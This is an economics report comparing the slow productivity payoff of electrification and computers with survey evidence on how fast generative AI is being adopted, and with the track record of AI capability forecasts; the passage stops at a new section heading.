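Devine's figures show how long factories had motors without this gain. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
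| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from a rarity to the main source of factory power, yet output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Group drive contributed to the fall, because many firms added motors to the shafts and belts they already had, which gave them more equipment without improving the factory.

### Why the gains came in the 1920s

According to David and Wright, total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for some three decades. It then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. David and Wright liken this broad growth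 to yeast, borrowing the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that lifts a whole economy, like yeast, and growth that pops up in scattered places, like mushrooms.

Several changes made unit drive worthwhile at about the same time. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper after 1914, as regional companies built large stations and long transmission lines. Factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Some power companies also offered expertise. Detroit Edison, for example, announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free.

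Old factories also delayed the gains, because firms had little reason to demolish sound steam-powered buildings. The new layout spread mainly when firms built new plants, and they built many in the 1920s. The machines had to change too. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to take their own motors.

Labour also became expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war and then the laws of 1920 and 1924 ended that flow. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay, adjusted for prices, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully, kept workers longer and had more reason to use them well. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine (1982), describes a further cause from the historian Alfred Chandler's work,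 the rise of large firms run by salaried managers, who could coordinate the flow of goods between plants.

David tried to separate the effect of motors from other causes by comparing industries. According to the website's summary, he estimated in 1990 that the growth of motors inside factories accounted for about half of the five-point jump in TFP growth. The rest came from other changes, including new production methods and working shifts. Comparing industries cannot fully separate these causes, because firms that bought new motors often changed their buildings, staff and methods too.

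Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as much as American ones did. British firms caught up quickly because they could copy a finished technology. But TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright think American firms did better partly because they had long experience with high wages and could hire many high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily. A forecaster who knew only how fast electric motors were spreading would have missed the large difference in gains between the two countries.

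### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) reports that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Growth was only slightly faster in the early 1990s.

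One explanation was that the statistics understated growth. Statisticians measure real output by dividing its money value by a price index, so growth looks too low if the index overstates inflation. In the mid-1990s a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David added between 0.6 and 1.1 points to the growth rate for 1966 to 1989 and got 0.64% to 1.14%, still below the earlier period's 1.4%. This comparison also assumes that the error began in 1966. If the price index had always been wrong by the same amount, correcting it would raise growth in both periods and leave the slowdown as large as before.

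Measurement error could have grown if people spent more on things whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, construction and services. These industries' share of private output rose from about 50% in 1947–1969 to about 60% in 1969–1990, but David calculated that the shift explained at most 12% of the slowdown. He thought new products were a more promising explanation, because their prices tend to fall fastest just after launch, before statisticians include them in the price index. He roughly estimated that new products rose from 9% to 46% of the goods in American supermarkets between the mid-1970s and 1992, assuming the average store stocked half of them. Computers probably contributed by making new products cheaper to design and track. Official output also left out conveniences such as 24-hour telephone booking. Measurement error was real and may have grown, but nobody had shown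 that it was big enough to explain the whole slowdown.

Another explanation was that computers were still a small part of the economy. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned about 0.9% of national output, while software grew by 15% a year and earned 0.7%. Their contribution to growth was therefore 17% × 0.009 + 15% × 0.007, or about 0.26 percentage points a year. This explains why computers did not produce a boom, but not why total factor productivity growth collapsed.

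Some firms also used computers badly. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times as much as buying it, because staff had to learn new programs, fix faults and keep files in order. Office workers chose fonts and formats for letters that a typist would once have just typed. Many companies kept their large central computers and used new desktop machines mainly as screens for them, much as factories had attached electric motors to old shafts. David blames both individual managers and the way the industry developed. In the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers displaced machines designed for particular jobs, such as word processors, and software companies kept adding features that most people never used.

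Economists also suspected that some computers helped their owners only at the expense of rivals. If an airline's booking system wins passengers from a competitor, the airline earns more, but no more people fly. This would explain why studies of individual firms found surprisingly high returns on computers while national productivity stayed flat. But when researchers accounted for skilled workers, training and reorganisation, most of the extra return disappeared. The firms that did well with computers had also spent heavily on these, and national accounts did not count that spending as investment.

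David's preferred explanation was delay. In 1979 computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. The share was 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992. By this measure the US economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified around 1900. David had also shown that a new method adds most to productivity growth after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose it cuts the cost of a product by a fraction d, and a share s of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − ds of its old level, and it falls each year at a rate of

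d × (yearly change in s) / (1 − ds)

If adoption follows the standard S-shaped curve, s, the share of production that has switched, grows fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator shrinks as s grows. With a 30% cost saving, it peaks when s is about 54%.

Productivity growth improved earlier than this rule suggests. US output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996. In the late 1990s and early 2000s it grew by roughly 3% a year, according to the article *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). David's measure of computerisation was probably still below 38% in 1997, although a share of equipment is only a rough guide to the share of production that had changed. Part of the revival came from the computer industry itself, which looked far more productive once statisticians allowed for the rising power of its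 machines.

The boom lasted about ten years. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, slides for a 2022 workshop, Syverson reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021. Electrification, by contrast, began an era of high growth that David and Wright date from the 1920s to the 1970s.

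### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes such delays to the spending that a general-purpose technology requires besides the equipment. Firms redesign their processes, train staff and develop new products. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost and not as investment. Measured productivity is therefore understated while firms are doing the work. Its growth is later overstated, because the benefits appear in output but the earlier work is not counted in the capital that produced them. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

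A hypothetical company has 100 employees, who each start with an output of one unit and improve by 2 points a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the company around a new technology. In year 4 everyone makes goods again, and the reorganisation adds four units of output.

| Year | Employees making goods | Employees reorganising | Output that statisticians count | Output including the value of the reorganisation work |
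|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 91.8 | 102 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 93.6 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Official productivity falls by 8% in year 2, rises by 2% in year 3 and jumps by 17.5% in year 4, although the employees become about 2% more productive every year. In year 4, the employees produce 106 of the 110 units and the reorganisation contributes the other four, but official figures attribute the whole increase to productivity because they never recorded the reorganisation as capital. An economist who looked at only one year would therefore conclude from year 2 that the technology had failed, or from year 4 that it was far more effective than it is.

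Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to US data on research, software and computer hardware. They estimated that the true level of total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the gap came from software and less from hardware, while the effect of AI was still small. The final version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), also gives 15.9%. The gap was still widening in 2017, so by this account American firms were still adding to their uncounted investment in software.

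These figures imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. That is a meaningful amount, but it explains a slowdown after 2004 only if the understatement was smaller before then, and the two levels alone do not show whether it was.

The J-curve is also a weak guide to the future because, while productivity is flat, national accounts don't distinguish a successful reorganisation that has yet to raise productivity from a failed one. Share prices may help to tell them apart. David cites research from 1997, revised in 1999, which found that investors valued firms with many computers far above the worth of their buildings and equipment. The researchers took this as evidence of uncounted assets. But technology shares crashed in 2000, so investors may have overvalued some firms in those years.

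### What people expected at the time

Engineers around 1900 underestimated how much electric motors would help factories and how long the change would take. Salesmen first promised savings on coal, which one engineer recalled as 20% to 60%. Where fuel made up 3% of a factory's costs, even a 60% saving would cut total costs by less than 2%. Manufacturers later reported that output rose by 20% or 30%, a much larger gain. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. During the 1890s most engineers advised that only the largest machines should have their own motors, and one writer called a motor for every tool "the extreme view".

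By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that manufacturers would soon use it even for very small machines. He was right about the direction, but unit drive did not become the most common system until after the First World War, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought the choice between group drive and unit drive was difficult in many cases. Another engineer, F. B. Duncan, called in 1904 for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook described only a trend in that direction. David calls this pattern "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of older people, because people see the distant future clearly but the path to it poorly.

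None of these engineers was forecasting national productivity. Devine took his productivity figures from a study by John Kendrick published in 1961, so flat figures could not have misled anyone in 1904. The engineers who guessed too low worked with motors every day, but they compared the power that motors used and overlooked what a factory could do without shafts.

With computers, people did look at the statistics. Solow's remark was about the present, but it became a standard argument against high hopes. In 1997 the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned that the country might face "an extended period of transition" with continuing growing pains, though productivity growth was already picking up. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had told Congress in 1996 that computers and telecommunications were part of a "once-in-a-century" change in the American economy. Greenspan's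 optimism looked right until 2004. After that, Blinder and Quandt's caution looked better, because the gains faded much sooner than those from electricity.

David's own record as a forecaster is mixed. In *Analytical Summary and Perspectives on Information Technologies, Productivity, Employment, and Working Conditions*, a paper for an OECD conference, David (1982) wrote that microprocessors had opened "prospects for the rapid evolution" of ways to handle information, which proved correct within a few years. In 1990, when many people were disappointed with computers, he argued that it was too early to give up on them, and productivity growth soon rose. In 1999 he and Wright suggested that networked hand-held devices and work from home were promising routes to a broad surge in productivity. The devices arrived within a decade, and both became common. But productivity growth in most rich countries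 was slower after 2004 than before, so they had foreseen the technology but expected too much of its economic effect.

The record therefore gives only partial support to the idea that people underestimate what they can't see. Anyone who judged motors in 1910 or microprocessors in 1987 by national productivity would have greatly underestimated them. Yet people who could see the technology improving often expected the economic benefits to arrive sooner or last longer than they did. The dispute over Solow's remark was about how much computing power was worth to the firms that bought it. Nobody in that dispute doubted that computers were getting better, and the price of a given amount of computing power was falling by about 20% a year at the time.

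### Where the comparison breaks down

David himself listed several differences between computers and dynamos. According to the website's summary of his 1990 article, he thought it was much harder to fit computers to human work than to wire a building for light and power. Electricity is used up when someone uses it, but information is so easy to copy that people can be swamped with messages they have to sort. A factory building eventually wears out, and its owner can choose a better layout when replacing it. A company's files and routines do not wear out in the same way, so nothing forces a redesign. If David was right, reorganising around computers could take longer than reorganising around motors.

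The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that electricity's timetable was of little use for predicting theirs. David replied with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. David admitted that it was odd to compare six years with 49, so he looked for a similar stage in the history of electricity. Its price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Triplett thought Sichel's estimate understated how quickly computing was becoming cheaper. David answered that larger programs used up much of the extra speed, so computing improved less for users than chip speeds did.

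Triplett's objection still partly holds. David's reply shows that the price of electricity also fell quickly, but only after its first two decades, whereas computer prices fell early on. The reply also relies on a measure of what computing was worth to its users, which was the point in dispute.

David found another resemblance in the speed of adoption. From 1899 to 1914, the share of factory power that came from motors inside the plant grew by 26.2% a year. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year. The match is weaker than it looks because his computer data ended in 1992, and he extended them to 1997 by assuming that the recent rate would continue. From 1979 to 1992, the growth rate was about 31% a year. David warned that such matches were probably just coincidences. He thought the history of motors could show that it was too soon to be disappointed in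 computers, but not that a productivity surge had to follow or when it would come.

The historical examples are also a biased sample. Economists study electricity because it succeeded. Technologies that never repay their cost go through the same early years of heavy spending and flat productivity, but few people write their histories. Without a count of those failures, nobody can say how often a disappointing start leads to a boom.

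Frey expects AI to raise productivity by less than computers did, because the two automate different things. Computers sped up calculation and made information easier to find. A spreadsheet could spread a user's mistake, but it did not make up results. AI produces finished-looking text and code that can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot, so an expert has to check it. Frey calls this a "verification tax". He cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Customer-support answers were standardised and easy to judge, while the programmers spent time prompting, waiting and correcting.

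A small model shows how far better AI could reduce this tax. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a document and one hour to check an AI's draft. If the draft is bad, which happens with probability p, the lawyer writes the document from scratch. The average time is

1 + 4p hours

When p, the chance that a draft is wrong, is 75%, AI saves no time. When p is 25%, the work takes two hours on average, and when the drafts are always right it takes one. Better AI can therefore make this lawyer up to four times as productive. Any further gain must come from checking faster or not checking at all. Frey's argument is weaker for software that automatic tests can check, since an hour of checking may become a minute. It matters most for work such as court filings and medical decisions, where someone must take responsibility for the result and checking takes almost as long as doing the work.

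Frey also thinks firms may damage themselves if they stop hiring junior staff, because those are the people who would later learn to check the work. He argues that to get the full benefit of AI, companies need records of where claims come from, audit trails and clear rules on who is responsible for mistakes. Courts, insurers and professional bodies would also have to change their practices, and he doubts they will do so as fast as new models appear. This part of his argument resembles David's account of the factories, whose owners had motors long before they had buildings to suit them.

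## How fast is AI being put to use, and what can an adoption curve hide?

American factories took about 20 years to go from a few electric motors to getting most of their power from them. New technologies often spread this way, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to convert. Economists usually describe the pattern with a *logistic curve*:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

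P is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t. K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt it. The parameter b is the speed, and a sets when adoption takes off.

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state. Hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing separate lines of corn, gave American farmers higher yields, but they had to buy it again every year. In Iowa b was about 1 a year, so hybrids went from 10% to 90% of the land in a little over four years. Southern states started much later, partly because breeders had to develop seed for local conditions and seed companies went first to the places with the most customers. Farmers also switched faster, and in larger numbers, where hybrids added more to their profits.

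The early part of an adoption curve is easy to misread. On a logistic curve that ends with everyone adopting the technology, the odds of adoption, P/(1 − P), grow by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. At 1% adoption the odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 11 gives 1 to 9, or 10%, and multiplying by 11 again gives 11 to 9, or 55%. Going from 1% to 10% therefore takes as long as going from 10% to 55%. If each step takes five years, adoption stays below 5% for the first three years, and many observers won't know anyone who uses the technology. Someone who extended a straight line from the first five years would expect 19% adoption after ten years instead of 55%.

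Forecasters who know about S-shaped curves can still make large errors, because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Suppose 1% of people use a technology this year and 2% next year. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 20% both fit these numbers exactly. They give 4.0% and 3.8% for the third year, a difference too small for a survey of 5,000 people to detect. Ten years after the first reading, they give 92% and 20%. A forecaster who picks the wrong curve will be too high or too low by a factor of more than four.

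Early data are also poor for estimating the speed of adoption. With 5,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone means that the odds in this example could be growing 1.4-fold or 2.8-fold a year. The technology would take more than ten years to get from 2% to 50% at the slower rate and less than four at the faster rate.

Even data from late in the adoption of a technology can lead forecasters to set its ceiling too low. Griliches had figures for most of the rise of hybrid corn, and he put the ceiling in some states well below 100%. When the economist Robert Dixon revisited the subject in 1980, hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in those states too. Hybrid seed had kept improving, so more farmers found it worth buying. A ceiling for AI based on how people use today's models could be too low for the same reason.

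### Trying AI, using it weekly and working with it

Whether AI is early or late on its adoption curve depends on what one counts. Some researchers count anyone who has ever used AI, while others count only people who used it in the past week, or measure how much working time it assists. The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, covers all of these for *generative AI*, which produces text, images or other material on request. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses this survey to report that 62% of working-age adults used generative AI in May 2026, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs.

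The other figures in the table are from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site, which publishes the survey's results. They appear in the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* and in two data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The last row is workers' own estimate of how much longer their work would have taken without AI.

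| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 62% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours that AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that AI saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

By the first row, generative AI is past its halfway point. By the third, it is about where electric motors were in 1899, when they supplied under 5% of the power for factory machinery. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the third row, would reach half of all work hours in the mid-2030s, but that projection deserves little trust. The same kind of curve drawn through the first row implies that 28% of adults were already using generative AI in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the actual rise must have been much steeper at first and slower afterwards.

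If people who use AI at work have the same hours as everyone else, the table suggests that AI assists about 16% of a typical user's working time. That is a little over six hours in a 40-hour week, and it saves them about two hours. Most of the growth since 2024 came from new users. Bick and colleagues found that the average time work users spent with generative AI was flat between November 2024 and May 2026, though it rose slightly outside work.

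According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. If that daily share holds for the 62% of working-age Americans who use generative AI, roughly 15% of all working-age Americans use it daily.

Other surveys give different totals. In February 2026, about half of US adults said they ever used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Yet the trade publication PPC Land reported that the polling firm SSRS had found 65% of Americans using AI every week in May. Use of AI can't have changed that much in three months. Pew asked about chatbots and SSRS about AI platforms, which people may understand more broadly. Surveys can also disagree about the direction of change. The Stanford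 lab lists two in which use at work kept rising and a third, by Hartley and colleagues, in which it fell.

Use also varies greatly between jobs. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70% did in only about one in six. Use ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. The researchers also looked at single tasks, such as preparing a research report, and found none for which more than 70% of the workers who do it used AI.

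### A quarter of firms or nine in ten

Estimates for firms are even further apart. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of them had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the figure rose to about 18%, which could have happened without any firm changing its use of AI.

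The new wording raised measured AI adoption but left its growth rate about the same. Under the old wording, the odds that a firm used AI grew roughly 1.65-fold a year from 2023 to late 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, shows adoption under the new wording rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which also means the odds grew about 1.65-fold a year. If that pace continued and the ceiling were 100%, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 under the new wording, but not until 2030 under the old.

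A short stretch of the adoption curve can be misleading. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management used a chart of the Census data to argue that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in some business function, after a steady rise since February. The survey question had changed in between, so we can't tell from these data whether the 2025 dip was real, but it wasn't the start of a long decline.

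Other counts of adopting firms are much higher. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) compares several and warns that they have different denominators. One uses payment records from the finance company Ramp. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses that count to state that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but Benaich points out that the records cover only Ramp's own sample of more than 85,000 businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives, gives an even higher figure.

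| Count | What makes a firm an adopter | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Current use of any of a list of technologies, including robotics | 69% (78% in the US) |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function, according to an employee | Nearly 90% |

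More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which helps to explain its high adoption figure. A typical American firm is small, and small firms adopt less. An owner who fills in a Census form also may not know whether staff use AI on their phones. In a staff note that TechInformed describes, Federal Reserve economists add that some respondents may claim to use AI because it sounds good. By the note's figures for late 2025, 18% of firms and about 41% of workers used AI, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

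### Faster than the personal computer

By most counts, generative AI has spread faster than earlier information technology. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of working-age Americans had used it (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer (PC) after three. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. They conclude that generative AI spread faster at work than the PC, and that its overall use outpaced both the PC and the internet by a wider margin.

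An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described adoption at work as only as fast as the PC's. It reported that nearly 40% of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024, and that 23% of workers had used it for work in the previous week. The latest version gives 45% and 27% for the same period. This difference of a few percentage points was enough to change the finding from adoption at work matching the PC's pace to exceeding it.

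Much of the head start comes from price. The first IBM PC, in 1981, cost more than $1,500 before any useful extras. People could try ChatGPT for free, and with little commitment, on a phone or computer they already owned. A faster rise in the number of users is therefore weak evidence that AI is more useful than the PC was.

Technologies were spreading faster long before AI. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, separates when a technology arrives from how widely people use it. Poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how early they got new technologies,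 but falling further behind in how widely people used them. Comin and Mestieri attribute about 80% of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these two changes. In their data, early arrival was not enough to raise incomes. Generative AI reached American offices early, but workers still use it in about one working hour in 16.

### Small effects on output and jobs

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board judged that AI's effect on US productivity growth was still small. Most of the recent pickup in that growth began before generative AI spread. They also found small and mixed effects on jobs, with some signs of change among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

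Yotzov and colleagues, working with central banks and a university, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 89% reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no difference to its number of employees. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the share who reported no effect was over 80%. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of about an hour and a half a week.

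The researchers averaged the executives' answers by giving each category a number. A "small" gain, of less than 5%, counted as 2.5%, and a "large" one counted as 7.5%. This produced an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years and an average effect on employment of about zero. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, so they expected most of the benefit to come later.

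Executives who notice no effect from AI and workers who report that it saves 2.2% of all working hours can both be right. The executives were judging sales per employee, which doesn't rise if workers spend the saved time on longer breaks or more careful work. A gain of 2% spread over three years is also hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a company's sales. But the workers may be overestimating the time saved. They had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and nobody checked their guesses against measured times.

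Tabarrok reports similar Census figures on jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, businesses reported in 95.7% of answers that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. They reported an increase in 2.3% and a decrease in 2.0%. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the share reporting no change was 94.6%.

Companies talk about AI far more than one would expect from these numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which draws on 490,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, reports that managers increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity, although its effects are not clear in national data. Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, linked this to the slow start of earlier technologies. The pattern fits the productivity J-curve, but it would fit just as well if managers were telling investors what they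 want to hear, and a count of mentions cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Some well-measured gains are large. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software its sellers already used. They compared small sellers who adopted the AI tools with similar sellers who didn't, before and after adoption. Monthly sales rose by 51.6% among the adopters, mostly because they received more orders, and the smallest firms had the largest percentage gains. The sellers didn't have to choose a product, connect it to their records or train anyone, because the platform had done that work for all of them. Higher sales don't necessarily mean higher productivity, but the adopters also spent less staff time on each order.

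Barwick and colleagues had complete records of which sellers used the AI, whereas most surveys rely on what people remember and recognise. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because someone who accepts an automatic writing suggestion may not think of it as generative AI. As companies put more AI inside ordinary software, surveys may miss more of its use.

### What adoption can reveal about capability

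Bick and colleagues' simple model helps to separate adoption from capability. For each task, the gain to the economy is

(the task's share of all work) × (the share of workers who use AI for it) × (how much more productive AI makes them)

and adding up the tasks gives the total. An adoption curve tracks only the middle term. Suppose half of the workers who analyse data use AI for it, and it makes them 10% more productive, so that the task as a whole gains 5%. If a better model raises the individual gain to 40%, the task gains 20%, four times as much, while the adoption curve stays at 50%. A person who used GPT-4 in 2024 and uses a much stronger model now counts as one user in both years.

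Low adoption is also weak evidence that AI can't do a job. In the same model, a worker starts using AI for a task when the gain outweighs burdens such as learning the tool, following privacy rules and taking the blame for mistakes. If AI's ability were the main obstacle, people who do the same task should mostly make the same choice. But Bick and colleagues found that the task explained only 11% of the variation in who used AI for what, while the task and the individual worker together explained 44%. Age, education and other background characteristics added little, so most of the increase comes from something else about the worker or the workplace.

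Experience may explain some of the growth in AI use. Among current users, those who had started at least six months earlier used generative AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in their jobs. Some of that gap probably exists because keener people started earlier. To account for this, the researchers compared workers in the same broad occupation whose other tasks happened to be more or less suited to AI. They estimated that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raised the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. If so, workers can keep using AI for more tasks, and the adoption curve can keep rising, for years without further improvement in the models.

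Economists have also tried to predict which jobs AI could affect, often by rating how well it could do each task. Bick and colleagues found that these ratings explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the rating. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the ratings predicted, and the researchers suspect that confidentiality rules and modest computer skills hold them back. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs often used AI more than predicted.

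Workers who use a tool every week, and firms that keep paying for it, presumably get something from it. About 61% of workers who read documents to gather technical information used AI for that task, which would be strange if AI were bad at it. Adoption data can therefore set a minimum for AI's usefulness, but they can't show how far the best systems exceed it.

The flat hours of existing users are harder to interpret. METR's time horizon for the best systems rose many times over between late 2024 and spring 2026, while the average work user spent no more time with generative AI. The new abilities may have been of little use in ordinary jobs. Progress could also hold hours down, because a system that finishes a longer task without supervision takes up less of a person's time. In that case, the time saved should have risen, but it only went from about 5% of a weekly user's working hours in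 late 2024 to 5.5% in spring 2026. Newer users, who may gain less, could have pulled the average down.

The survey may account for some of this. Workers estimate the extra hours they would have needed without AI by choosing a bracket, and the top bracket is "more than 4." Someone who saved five hours a week in 2024 and saves 20 now would give the same answer both times.

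## How have forecasts of AI capability compared with what happened?

Forecasting contests give more direct evidence than surveys of workers, which cannot show how good the best AI systems are. Several groups have kept records of AI forecasting contests since 2021. In most of these contests, forecasters underestimated progress, but there are clear exceptions, and some of the records overlap.

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a best guess. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well judged, about one result in ten should land above the range and one in ten below it. A single miss proves little, but a run of results above the range means the forecaster expected too little progress and was too confident.

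### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who led an AI research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best score on it to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%.

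Forecasters were also too low on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. On a test of recognising actions in videos, the result was 75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%. The fourth benchmark measured robustness, meaning how well a system recognises pictures that someone has slightly altered to fool it. Progress there was slower than expected, at 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

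The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, so the result came about three years early. They had predicted a rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but scores rose to 50.3%. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the predicted gain was 0.67 and the actual gain was 2.61, so they had expected about a quarter of the progress that took place.

Part of the error was bad luck, because Google released its record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts closed. Entrants also earned only about $20 a question on average, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters who were paid more and faced no such limit, had given only about a one-in-four chance that scores would pass 50.3% even by 2026.

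In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) acknowledged that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too. He therefore registered his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

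Forecasters got much closer to the results on two questions soon after a large surprise, but two questions are too few to show that anyone had learned to forecast AI. The official score also depended on the contest's rules, which did not allow calculators. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code.

### A tournament with no overall bias

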